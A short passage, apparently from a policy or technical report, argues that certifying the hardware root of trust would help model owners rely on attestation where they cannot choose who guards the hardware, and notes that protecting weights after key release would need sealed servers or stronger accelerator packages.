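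The argument for certified hardware is strongest where the model's owner cannot choose who guards the hardware, as on customers' premises and, to a lesser degree, in rented data centres. A certificate for the root of trust would give these owners better evidence that they can rely on attestation, and is realistic with existing protection profiles. Only a sealed server or a much stronger accelerator package would also protect the weights after the key is released, and neither has a suitable protection profile or a buyer that insists on one.
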